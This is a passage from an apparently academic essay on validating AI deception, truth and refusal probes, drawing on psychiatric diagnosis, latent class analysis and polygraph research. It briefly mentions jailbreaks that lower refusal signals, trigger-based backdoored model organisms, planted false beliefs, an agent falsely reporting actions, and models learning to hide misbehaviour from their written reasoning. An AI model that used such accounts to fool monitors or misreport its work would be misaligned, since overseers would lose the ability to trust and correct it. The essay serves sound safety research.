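The truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested on negated statements are a harder case, and the explanation for their failure has changed since. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are involved. A general direction $g$ points from false to true for every statement. A polarity-sensitive direction $p$ points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. They approximate the activations for a statement as

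$$h = \mu + \tau g + \tau s\,p,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose researchers train a probe only on affirmative statements by subtracting averages. True ones average $\mu + g + p$ and false ones $\mu - g - p$, so the probe's direction is $2(g + p)$, or $w = g + p$ if we ignore the factor of 2. For negated statements, the difference between true and false is $2(g - p)$. The gap between their scores is therefore

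$$w^\top \cdot 2(g - p) = 2(g + p)^\top(g - p) = 2\left(|g|^2 - |p|^2\right).$$

If $g$ and $p$ are orthogonal, the gap for affirmative statements is $2(|g|^2 + |p|^2)$, so negation makes the gap smaller. If $p$ is longer than $g$, the gap for negated statements is negative, and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. The formula for negated statements holds even if $g$ and $p$ aren't orthogonal, because the cross terms cancel.

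For example, let $g$ be (2, 0) and $p$ be (0, 1), leaving out $\mu$. The probe is then (2, 1). True and false affirmative statements score 5 and −5, and true and false negated statements score 3 and −3, so the probe classifies all four correctly. If $p$ is (0, 3) instead, the probe is (2, 3). A true negated statement, (2, −3), now scores 4 − 9 = −5 and a false one scores 5, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement.

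In these sentences, $\tau s$ is 1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", which is both false and negated. It is −1 for both versions of "Paris is in Australia". So $p$ may just track whether the city and the country belong together, before the model accounts for the word "not".

Bürger and colleagues found that $g$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". A classifier based on $g$ was 94% accurate on 104 clear-cut replies from role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites. However, they looked at only one layer per model (layer 12 for Llama 3 8B) and tested no interventions.

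Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had AUROCs near 0 on negated ones, so they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, $p$ accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and $g$ for about 0.1. From these figures, our formula predicts a reversed gap about 58% as large as the gap for affirmative statements. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, and $g$ dominated in the middle layers, where the affirmative probes also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general fact about truth in language models.

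For simple facts, detection may have failed on negated statements mainly because researchers read the activations at too early a layer, rather than because their concept of truth was too simple, as they had reason to suspect. Reading a later layer can fix the problem without a second direction.

The concept is more doubtful for other kinds of statement. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting several cities, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and they generalised much less well as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions, and could improve generalisation on simple facts. So far, there is good evidence for a direction that tracks simple factual truth, but not for one that tracks everything the model could work out to be true.

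### Refusal and harmfulness

Removing the refusal direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and some researchers assumed this was because the model no longer represented the requests as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested this assumption on three chat models. To separate harmfulness from refusal, it used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

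Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each place. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are orthogonal. The low similarity alone proves little, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost orthogonal. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate didn't distinguish them either.

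They therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave Qwen2 a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left its answer at "No". This result is much better evidence than the low cosine that harmfulness and refusal are two concepts.

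Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, lowered the refusal reading, but the harmfulness reading often stayed high. A monitor based on harmfulness could therefore catch requests that one based on refusal would miss.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) made a related comparison between refusal and moral judgement in newer models. The cosine between the two was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. The Qwen result is weak because activations at the token where the model decides vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so chance could produce cosines of 0.4 to 0.5. In a patching experiment on OLMo-3, refusal depended on a signal of harm but on little of the wider moral content that affected moral judgements. This fits the idea that harmfulness is an input to refusal rather than the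 same thing. But the main causal test covered only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and Llama seemed to draw on broader moral content.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether refusal itself should be split further. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. Their cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more context.

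Steering alone would have suggested that the different categories of refusal were a single concept. But when Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Sparse autoencoders suggested that the categories share a core set of features and also have more specialised ones. One concept may therefore be enough to predict whether a model will refuse, but explaining why requires several.

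### One deception or many

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that the concept of deception should also be split. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained probes by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, but they wrote a separate pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. The choice of instructions mattered far more than the layer, the tokens or the facts in the training data, and explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' performance.

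On ten deception datasets, a probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 in Gemma 2 9B. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type of probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the same scores it was judged on, so part of the gain may be luck. Luck doesn't explain all of it, because the best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

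This shows that some probes reliably suit some datasets, but not that the reason is a match in the type of deception. To test that, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each type. The matched probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets. Random rankings would give about 3, so matching seems to help, but half the probes weren't among the best at detecting their own type. The matched probe beat the standard probe on 12 datasets, but this is weaker evidence that type matters, because a mismatched probe often beat the standard one too.

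The probes' scores also don't divide neatly into 16 types. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The counterfeit probe fell outside every group, even though its instructions (to make up sources or evidence) were very similar to those for forgery (to fabricate details or evidence). If the forgery probe differs more from the counterfeit probe than from the white lies probe, the groups may partly reflect the wording of the instructions.

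Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. Probes for seven harmless behaviours, including jokes and role-play, formed a separate group, which suggests that the deception probes share something more specific than an unusual prompt. But Kumar's experiments showed that what they share could be the instruction to deceive. The evidence best supports a shared signal with a few variants, much like refusal, but it comes from one layer of one model.

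One of their results may be a better guide to where to split the concept. On MASK questions about well-known facts, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The truth probes also reversed, because of a second property, negation. In this case, the second property could be whether the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer that was bad for the company, and the standard probe flagged it as deceptive. Researchers could test this explanation by independently varying whether the role calls for a lie and whether the model tells one.

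Splitting a concept also increases false alarms. If a developer runs 16 probes that each flag 1% of honest answers, and their errors are independent, about 15% of honest answers will set off at least one probe. To check whether a type needs its own probe, researchers could train one probe on the other 15 types and test it on that type. If it does as well as the probe trained on that type, a separate concept isn't needed for detecting it.

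### Ad hoc revisions and the held-back method

A revision is ad hoc if its only support is the result that prompted it. Suppose a deception probe misses a quarter of the lies in a test, and its designers then redefine its target as "active deception", a category that excludes the missed lies. The probe and the test now agree, but the designers could have produced this agreement whatever the probe had missed. Trying many definitions can also produce agreement by chance. If a team tries 20 useless definitions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

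To test a revised concept, researchers can hold back one method while they revise, then predict its result. They should write down the revised definition and the prediction before they run the held-back method. The result can support the revision only if the original concept predicts something different. The held-back method should also be unlikely to share the other methods' errors. If the prediction fails and the researchers use that result to revise the concept again, they need another method to test the new version.

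Suppose a probe flags the travel assistant when it says the pool is open to earn a commission, but not when it says so because the company told it to. Behavioural tests count both answers as known falsehoods. The team decides to separate strategic from instructed falsehoods, and holds back an experiment that ablates the probe's direction. Each kind of prompt produces 80 false answers out of 100 before the ablation. The possible explanations predict different results:

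| Explanation | False answers for commission | False answers on instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of deception, which depends on this direction | Below 30 | Below 30 |
| Two kinds, and only the strategic kind depends on it | Below 30 | Above 70 |
| The model doesn't use this direction to deceive | Above 70 | Above 70 |

The second row would support the split if the assistant still answers unrelated questions correctly. This test is imperfect because the direction comes from the probe and could share its errors. Patching between prompts that weren't used to train the probe would be a stricter test.

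The earlier revisions meet this standard to different degrees. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues changed the labels for the probes and then confirmed the change with interventions, though earlier edits had made success likely. Zhao and colleagues came closest to meeting the standard, since they separated harmfulness from refusal by reading activations and then tested a case where the two should have opposite effects on behaviour. Bürger and colleagues tested their truth direction on many new kinds of statement, but only by reading activations. The 16 types of deception have so far been used to predict only the results of more probes.

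### How far a concept can drift

A revised concept can pass such a test and still not help researchers answer their original question. Suppose they want to know whether a model will mislead its users. They start with deception, replace it with "false statements under a dishonest instruction" because the labels are easier to get, and then replace that with "whatever this direction detects" because the readings are more consistent. Agreement between methods may improve with each change, but researchers would learn little from the final concept about whether the model misleads users when it hasn't been instructed to be dishonest.

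Replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" in Othello lost no information about the board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the labels back. Separating harmfulness from refusal also kept the original questions, and let researchers ask them one at a time. Researchers who revise the concept of deception should likewise check that they can still answer the questions they started with. For example, if they split deception into several types, they should be able to say which types involve misleading a user and whether a model could mislead a user in a way that none of the types covers.

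A concept can also drift without anyone changing the definition. Friedman and Duede point out that labels such as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit the data for a truth probe about as well as "true" does. The difference hardly matters for the capital of France, but if a model had discovered a flaw in a safety test that the experts still trusted, a probe for expert opinion would give the wrong result for what the model believes.

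One safeguard is to choose some clear cases before revising the concept. For deception, a clear positive could be the agent that reported deleting threads it hadn't touched, and a clear negative could be an actor reciting a false line. The revision can change how doubtful cases are classified, such as the secret agent and the President, but it should normally not change the classification of the clear ones.

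Even judgments about clear cases can be wrong. A cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, although its temperature hardly changes. People could accept the thermometer reading because they could explain their mistake, since the same air feels warmer to a hand that has just been in the cold. Researchers who want to overrule a clear case of deception should be able to explain in a similar way why it looked deceptive. If they can't, they should give the revised concept a new name and treat the original question as unanswered.

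## Calibrating detectors without certain labels

Clear cases can show whether a detector gets the easy answers right, but researchers also need to know how often it errs on ordinary answers, which have no certain labels. Psychiatrists have a similar problem. A doctor can confirm an HIV infection by finding the virus, but Solomon (2022) notes in *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* that psychiatrists still have almost no laboratory tests for diagnosis. They have had to find other ways to evaluate their diagnoses.

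### Agreement between clinicians

If two clinicians give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong. Solomon cites a 1949 study in which clinicians agreed on individual diagnoses only about 20% of the time.

Even high agreement can be misleading. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 20 of the same 100 patients. They agree that 10 patients have it and that 70 don't, so they agree on 80%. But if each had picked 20 patients at random, they would still have agreed on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

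$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.38,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It also depends on how common the diagnosis is. If each clinician had diagnosed 50 patients and they had still agreed on 80%, kappa would have been 0.60.

The American Psychiatric Association tested selected diagnoses at eleven academic centres before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in 2013. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. These are some of the kappas, most of them from Florian Seemüller's contribution to the collection *DSM-5*. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* also gives the figure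 for depression, with the rating "questionable".

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |

If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the second clinician confirmed only about half of the first one's diagnoses. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had good to very good reliability. Three had "unacceptable" reliability, and Psychiatric News reported that the task force had substantially revised or dropped each one. Six more, including depression and generalized anxiety, had low but acceptable scores.

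Clinicians agree more easily if they ask the same questions. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports kappas from 0.30 for social anxiety disorder to 0.90 for PTSD when trained interviewers used a standardized interview. The study had only 60 participants, from a different population than the field trials, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A shared script can also raise kappa by leading interviewers to make the same errors, for example if a question about tiredness picks up healthy people who work night shifts.

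Studies that use judges to label deception should report kappa too. DeceptionBench's 97.1% agreement with human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. If the judge and the raters had each called 98% of answers deceptive, for example, kappa would have been only 0.26.

### Evidence from outside the diagnosis

The task force behind DSM-III, the 1980 edition, knew that agreement wasn't enough. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, it focused on agreement because it had little evidence for validating the diagnoses, and it hoped validation would follow.

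The psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze had proposed a way to do this in 1970. They listed five kinds of evidence: clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and family studies. Most of this evidence goes beyond the symptoms used to make the diagnosis, so it can count against the diagnosis. For instance, patients can have the listed symptoms without their relatives having the same illness.

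Robins and Guze used this approach to ask whether schizophrenia with a good prognosis was a mild form of the illness. Close relatives of patients with a poor prognosis were more likely to have schizophrenia, while relatives of patients with a good prognosis were more likely to have mood disorders. Robins and Guze concluded that these were different illnesses. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, credit them with providing the basis for a separate diagnosis in DSM-III. There were many exceptions, such as patients with a poor prognosis who did well and relatives of such patients who had mood disorders. Robins and Guze expected better diagnostic criteria to remove these exceptions.

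Later research mostly disappointed them. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* compares their five criteria with what psychiatrists have since learned. Laboratory abnormalities aren't specific to any one disorder, patients often have several disorders at once, many diagnoses change over time, and many different disorders can occur in one family.

### When validators disagree

In 1980 the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler expanded the list to eight kinds of evidence, which he called validators. The committee that oversees changes to DSM-5 now uses eleven, and different validators can support different categories.

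*The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) describes two rival ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. Clinicians agreed more often about Tsuang and Winokur's subtypes, which also did better in follow-up studies. The World Health Organization's subtypes were more stable over the long term and ran more strongly in families. More evidence of the same kinds wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter, because psychiatrists first had to decide which validators mattered most.

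Kendler at first went by the bulk of the evidence. He separated simple delusional disorder from schizophrenia because most of the validators differed, even though antipsychotic drugs help with both. By 1990 he accepted that some conflicts required value judgements. The DSM guidelines now give six of the eleven validators high priority, but Solomon finds no published justification for the choice. Usefulness can also matter. For example, a broad definition of autism lets more children get educational support. Kendell and Jablensky went further and suggested that psychiatrists aim for useful categories, since valid ones may be unattainable.

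Deception researchers will have to make similar choices, such as whether to predict harmful actions or to show that the model uses a representation. They should decide before they see which validator gives their detector the best results.

### One construct at several levels

The US National Institute of Mental Health took another approach with its Research Domain Criteria. Researchers study a construct narrower than a diagnosis, such as the response to threat, at several levels, including genes, cells, brain circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. They might recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, whatever the diagnosis, and compare each person's startle reflex, brain activity and self-reported fear.

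Researchers could do the equivalent for a language model by taking one capability that strategic deception requires, such as representing what the user believes, and studying it in the training data, activations, circuits and answers. This could reveal which parts of deception the methods can measure well. But studying several levels doesn't tell researchers which one to trust when they disagree, as when a patient has a strong startle reflex but reports no fear. Zautra (2024), in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*, argues that the problem is wider because each framework now competing with the DSM has its own standard of validity.

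### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Researchers can sometimes estimate the error rates of several tests without knowing the right answer for any case. Latent class analysis does this by assuming that each case belongs to one of two hidden classes, here deceptive and honest, and that each test flags a fixed share of each class.

Three tests that each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate $\pi$, each test's sensitivity $s_i$, and each test's false positive rate $f_i$. If the tests' errors are independent within each class, the share of each pattern is

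$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \pi\prod_{i=1}^{3} s_i^{x_i}(1-s_i)^{1-x_i} + (1-\pi)\prod_{i=1}^{3} f_i^{x_i}(1-f_i)^{1-x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if test $i$ flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. With only two tests, there would be three independent shares for five unknowns, which isn't enough.

Suppose a probe, a behavioural test and a judge produce these results on 10,000 answers:

| Result | Number of answers |
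|---|---|
| Flagged by all three | 1,032 |
| Flagged by exactly two | 328 for each pair |
| Flagged by exactly one | 712 for each test |
| Flagged by none | 5,848 |

In the solution, 20% of the answers are deceptive, and each test flags 80% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. At these rates, all three tests should flag 2,000 × 0.8³ = 1,024 deceptive answers and 8,000 × 0.1³ = 8 honest ones, for a total of 1,032. Swapping the labels "deceptive" and "honest" would fit equally well, so researchers also have to assume that the tests do better than chance.

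The method works because tests with independent errors have only one reason to agree more often than chance, which is that the answers are a mixture of two classes. Each test flags 24% of all answers, so two unrelated tests would both flag 5.76%. In fact, each pair flags 13.6%. The difference, 7.84 percentage points, is the covariance of the two tests, and it depends on the base rate and on how well each test separates the classes:

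$$\text{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = \pi(1-\pi)(s_i-f_i)(s_j-f_j) = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.0784.$$

Shared errors add to the covariance, so the analysis overestimates the accuracy of the tests that share them. Suppose the team replaces the judge with a second probe that always gives the same result as the first. All three tests still catch 80% of deceptive answers and flag 10% of honest ones. But the solution now puts the share of deceptive answers at 24%, with two probes that are always right and a behavioural test that catches only 57% of deceptive answers and flags 14% of honest ones. The only test with independent errors looks like the worst of the three. The solution fits the data perfectly, so the team can't tell from the fit that it is wrong.

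Latent class analysis can't show what the hidden classes represent either. Suppose 20% of the answers are role-play, and each test flags 80% of role-play and 10% of everything else. This would produce exactly the results in the table. If role-play were equally common among deceptive and honest answers, none of the tests would help detect deception.

Four tests give 15 independent shares for nine unknowns, which leaves six to check the fit or to estimate some of the shared error. But different assumptions about which errors are shared can fit about equally well and imply different accuracies. Another option is to run two tests on two sets of prompts with different base rates, such as prompts with and without a commission. This gives six independent shares for six unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both sets. The error rates may differ if one of the tests responds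 to the mention of money.

### From patients to models

Several of the psychiatric validators have rough equivalents for models.

| Psychiatric evidence | Equivalent for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the illness | When the property appears in training and whether it lasts | Further training changes the model being studied |
| Illness in the family | Whether models with the same ancestor have it | Related models share almost everything else too |
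| Response to treatment | Whether ablation, steering or retraining changes it | An intervention may remove the signs and leave the cause |
| The patient's account | What the model reports about itself | Developers have trained the model's answers |

A more basic difficulty is that models have no natural population. The DSM-5 field trials took consecutive patients at each site, so the base rates at least described the people who went there. In a deception benchmark, the designers choose the base rate. Researchers could sample conversations from real use, but the results might not apply after the developer changes the system prompt or releases a new model.

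Copies of a model aren't independent cases either. A thousand conversations with one model are more like a thousand interviews with one patient than one interview each with a thousand patients. If a study runs each of $m$ models $k$ times, and results from the same model have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With 10 models, 100 runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same model, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 20 independent cases. The number is lower if the models share a base model.

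This common descent also makes family evidence harder to interpret. Solomon reports that when one twin has schizophrenia, the other also has it in about 50% of identical pairs and about 5% of fraternal pairs, which is evidence of a genetic contribution. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base share their starting weights and often much of their later training data. If the same deception probe works on both, they may have inherited the same way of representing deception as a topic. However, researchers can run an experiment on models that psychiatrists can't run on patients. They can copy a partly trained model, continue training the copies on different data, and see which of them develop the property.

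Response to treatment is not a very specific validator. SSRI antidepressants help some people with depression, anxiety, social phobia or bulimia, so a patient's improvement doesn't show which of these they had. Similarly, an intervention that reduces deception, role-play and obedience together is weak evidence about deception. Retraining can also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Some OpenAI models learned to keep signs of misbehaviour out of their written reasoning, so anyone who judged the retraining by that reasoning would have thought it had worked. Ablation and steering are better equivalents of treatment because researchers can switch them off and check whether the behaviour returns.

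### Psychiatric symptoms in a language model

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, applied psychiatric concepts to Gemma-2-27B. They used the network theory of mental disorders instead of human diagnoses such as depression, which involve feelings a model may not have. In this theory, a disorder is a set of symptoms that keep each other going by causing one another. For example, guilt may lead to a depressed mood, which leads to hopelessness, which makes the guilt worse.

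They chose 14 symptoms that can take the form of thoughts, such as pessimism, anxiety and grandiosity, and left out others, such as disturbed sleep. They trained a sparse autoencoder with labelled sentences so that each symptom had its own feature. On average, a feature detected 87% of the sentences that expressed its symptom and falsely flagged 1% of the others.

Lee and colleagues then asked the model the same 22 questions about itself in each of 100 rounds and included its answers from the previous round in the prompt. During the first 50 rounds, they steered the model towards one symptom. The readings for other symptoms generally rose as well. After the steering stopped, the readings often settled above zero, and telling the model to forget the earlier discussion didn't always bring them close to zero.

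The labels are less independent than they seem because one OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the training sentences and a related one, GPT-4o, labelled them. The researchers kept only sentences for which GPT-4o's labels included the intended one, which guaranteed that the two would agree. But they also included sentences that only defined a symptom or denied having it, which is a good precaution against detecting only the topic.

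Lee and colleagues used the same autoencoder to steer the model and to measure the result. They switched off the steering before each measurement, so they weren't just detecting the vector they had added. But a model steered towards pessimism writes pessimistic sentences, and the feature was trained to recognise such sentences. They had also dropped three other thought patterns, including perfectionism, because steering towards them worked relatively poorly.

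The persistence may also have a simple explanation. Once the steering had stopped, only the text of the previous answers carried over from one round to the next, so the model may have just continued in the same gloomy tone. To test this, researchers could give an unsteered model equally gloomy answers written by a person. They could also look for effects outside the conversation, such as whether a pessimistic model turns down good bets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on activations, which may not match behaviour, and they don't claim that the model feels distress.

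### Planted beliefs

Researchers can also train a model to have the property, which creates cases whose status they know. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, language models wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, as if it were true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in a prompt and editing specific weights.

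They tested how deeply the model believed each fact in three ways.

- **Generality.** The model had to use the fact in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.
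- **Internal representation.** A probe trained on general knowledge had to classify the planted fact as true and the original fact as false.

Editing weights did badly throughout. Prompting did well on generality and usually passed the probe test, but the model often gave up the fact when challenged. A probe and a set of practical tasks would therefore both have indicated that the model believed the fact, and only the challenges gave evidence against it. Facts planted with documents mostly passed all three tests. In another model, Qwen3-32B, more reasoning didn't consistently weaken them, although the researchers tested only up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

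The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether this model believes the law depends on how much weight we give each test.

Planted false beliefs are useful for calibration because they differ from what most people say, whereas a model's beliefs about ordinary facts usually don't. If a model really believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a belief probe should classify that statement as true, and a lie detector should classify the model as honest when it says so. But researchers would have to confirm the belief through behaviour first, because they can't use a probe to confirm that the planting worked and then count the same result as evidence for the probe.

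### Whether planted states resemble natural ones

A detector that works on planted beliefs may still fail on natural ones if the two differ inside the model. Slocum and colleagues looked for such differences in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more subjects without planting anything about them. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested them on the remaining one.

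These probes still classified most of the planted falsehoods as false. They failed only among the most plausible falsehoods planted with documents, where they misclassified all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other facts. The probes relied partly on features that responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages. The planted true facts were meant to control for such traces, but they can't have removed every difference, since documents about a false fact may express more surprise than documents about a true one. A deception detector calibrated on planted cases could depend on similar traces and miss deception that arose in ordinary training.

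Smith and colleagues think that models trained to deceive, known as model organisms, are promising, but point out that researchers still have to establish what such a model believes and wants, as with any other model. Training a model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears gives researchers perfect labels for the misbehaviour, but later work on one well-known set of these models suggests that they were following a conditioned reflex, like the model that gave Alice wrong answers.

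As a control, researchers could train a second model in the same way to do something harmless when it sees the same trigger. If a deception detector flags both models, it is responding to the trigger or to traces of the training. Researchers could also plant deception in several ways, such as with documents, examples and rewards, and check whether the detector's error rates are similar for each. They would still be assuming that natural deception resembles at least one of the planted kinds.

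### What happened with human lies

Research on human lie detection shows how much this assumption can matter. A polygraph records signs such as sweating, breathing and pulse while someone answers questions. In a typical laboratory study, researchers tell some volunteers to steal an object and deny it, while others have nothing to hide. The labels are certain, but the volunteers who lie do so on instruction and lose little if they are caught. In a real investigation, an innocent suspect may also be frightened, and fear can look like deception on the polygraph.

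In 2003, the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents did much better than chance but were far from perfect, and that their accuracy was almost certainly lower in the field than in studies. Lie detection by brain scan has the same problem, because researchers in most studies told volunteers to lie about things such as which card they were holding. In 2010, a federal magistrate judge in Tennessee recommended excluding brain scans that a defendant had offered as evidence of his honesty, partly because the method's error rate outside the laboratory was unknown.

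Many deception probes have been calibrated in much the same way, on models instructed to lie. The comparison is inexact because a model has no pulse and may not fear being caught. But the instruction to lie can itself produce signals in a model too. Kumar found that a probe flagged models that had been told to lie but had answered correctly.

If a study uses real lies instead, someone has to find out which statements were lies. Polygraph researchers have often relied on confessions. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. The police question only those 60, and 30 confess. All 30 confessors failed the test, so a study of the confirmed cases would report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 60%.

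Developers would make the same mistake if they investigated only the conversations that their detector flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent runs contain a false report, and the detector flags 60 of those 100. If people also check a random tenth of the unflagged runs against the agents' logs, they should find about 4 of the 40 that the detector missed. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of about 60%. The estimate is rough with so few cases, but it comes from runs in which nobody told the model to lie.

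## Comparing findings without a fixed anatomy

Calibration can show how often a probe and a circuit search are each wrong, but not whether they have found the same thing. Neuroscientists can often use location to tell. If two methods point to the same part of the brain, each result is evidence about the other.

### What a location does

Suppose one team's scans show that a patch of cortex low in the right temporal lobe is more active when people look at faces than at objects. A second team describes a patient who can't recognise faces after a stroke destroyed that patch. A third team records from electrodes in the patch in another patient and finds cells that fire when that patient sees a face. Scans measure blood flow instead of firing, strokes rarely damage only one region, and electrodes reach only a few cells. But the three results support one another because they concern the same patch.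 They could have conflicted, for example if the stroke patient couldn't recognise faces even though the patch was intact.

Locations also let researchers compare findings between people. Researchers stretch each person's scan to fit a standard brain and report each location as three distances in millimetres from a fixed point. Anyone who finds activity at one location can then look up what other studies found at the same coordinates. This works because human brains share a fixed anatomy.

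Looking up a region can also mislead. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive. Activity there does not by itself show that someone is lying. Inferring a mental process from brain activity is called reverse inference, which the psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed in 2006. Like a probe's precision, the strength of the inference depends on the base rate and on how often the region is active without the mental process.

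Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with speech. In a database of imaging results, it was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. If the probability that a comparison involves language starts at 50%, finding the area active raises it to only 69%.

### Double dissociation and its limits

Activity in a brain region doesn't show that the region causes anything, so neuroscientists also study damage. A patient with damage to region A might recognise faces but be unable to read. Region A may be specific to reading, or reading may be the harder task and be impaired first by any damage. If a second patient, with damage to region B, can read but can't recognise faces, difficulty alone can't explain both cases. This pattern is called a double dissociation. He and colleagues report that evidence from brain damage separates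 language from navigation, reasoning and mathematics.

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani compared did badly by this standard, because removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

A double dissociation still doesn't prove that a system has separate parts for the two tasks. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut analysed a small network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to a second set did the reverse, although neither set was reserved for one kind of word. The second set refined the network's rough first estimate of a word's meaning, and concrete words relied on it more because they had richer meanings in the network. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have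 quite different effects. A researcher who tries many ablations and reports the two clearest results could therefore find a double dissociation by chance.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar point in 2017 with a simulated microprocessor from an early games console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but no transistor is dedicated to that game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that different programs use in different ways.

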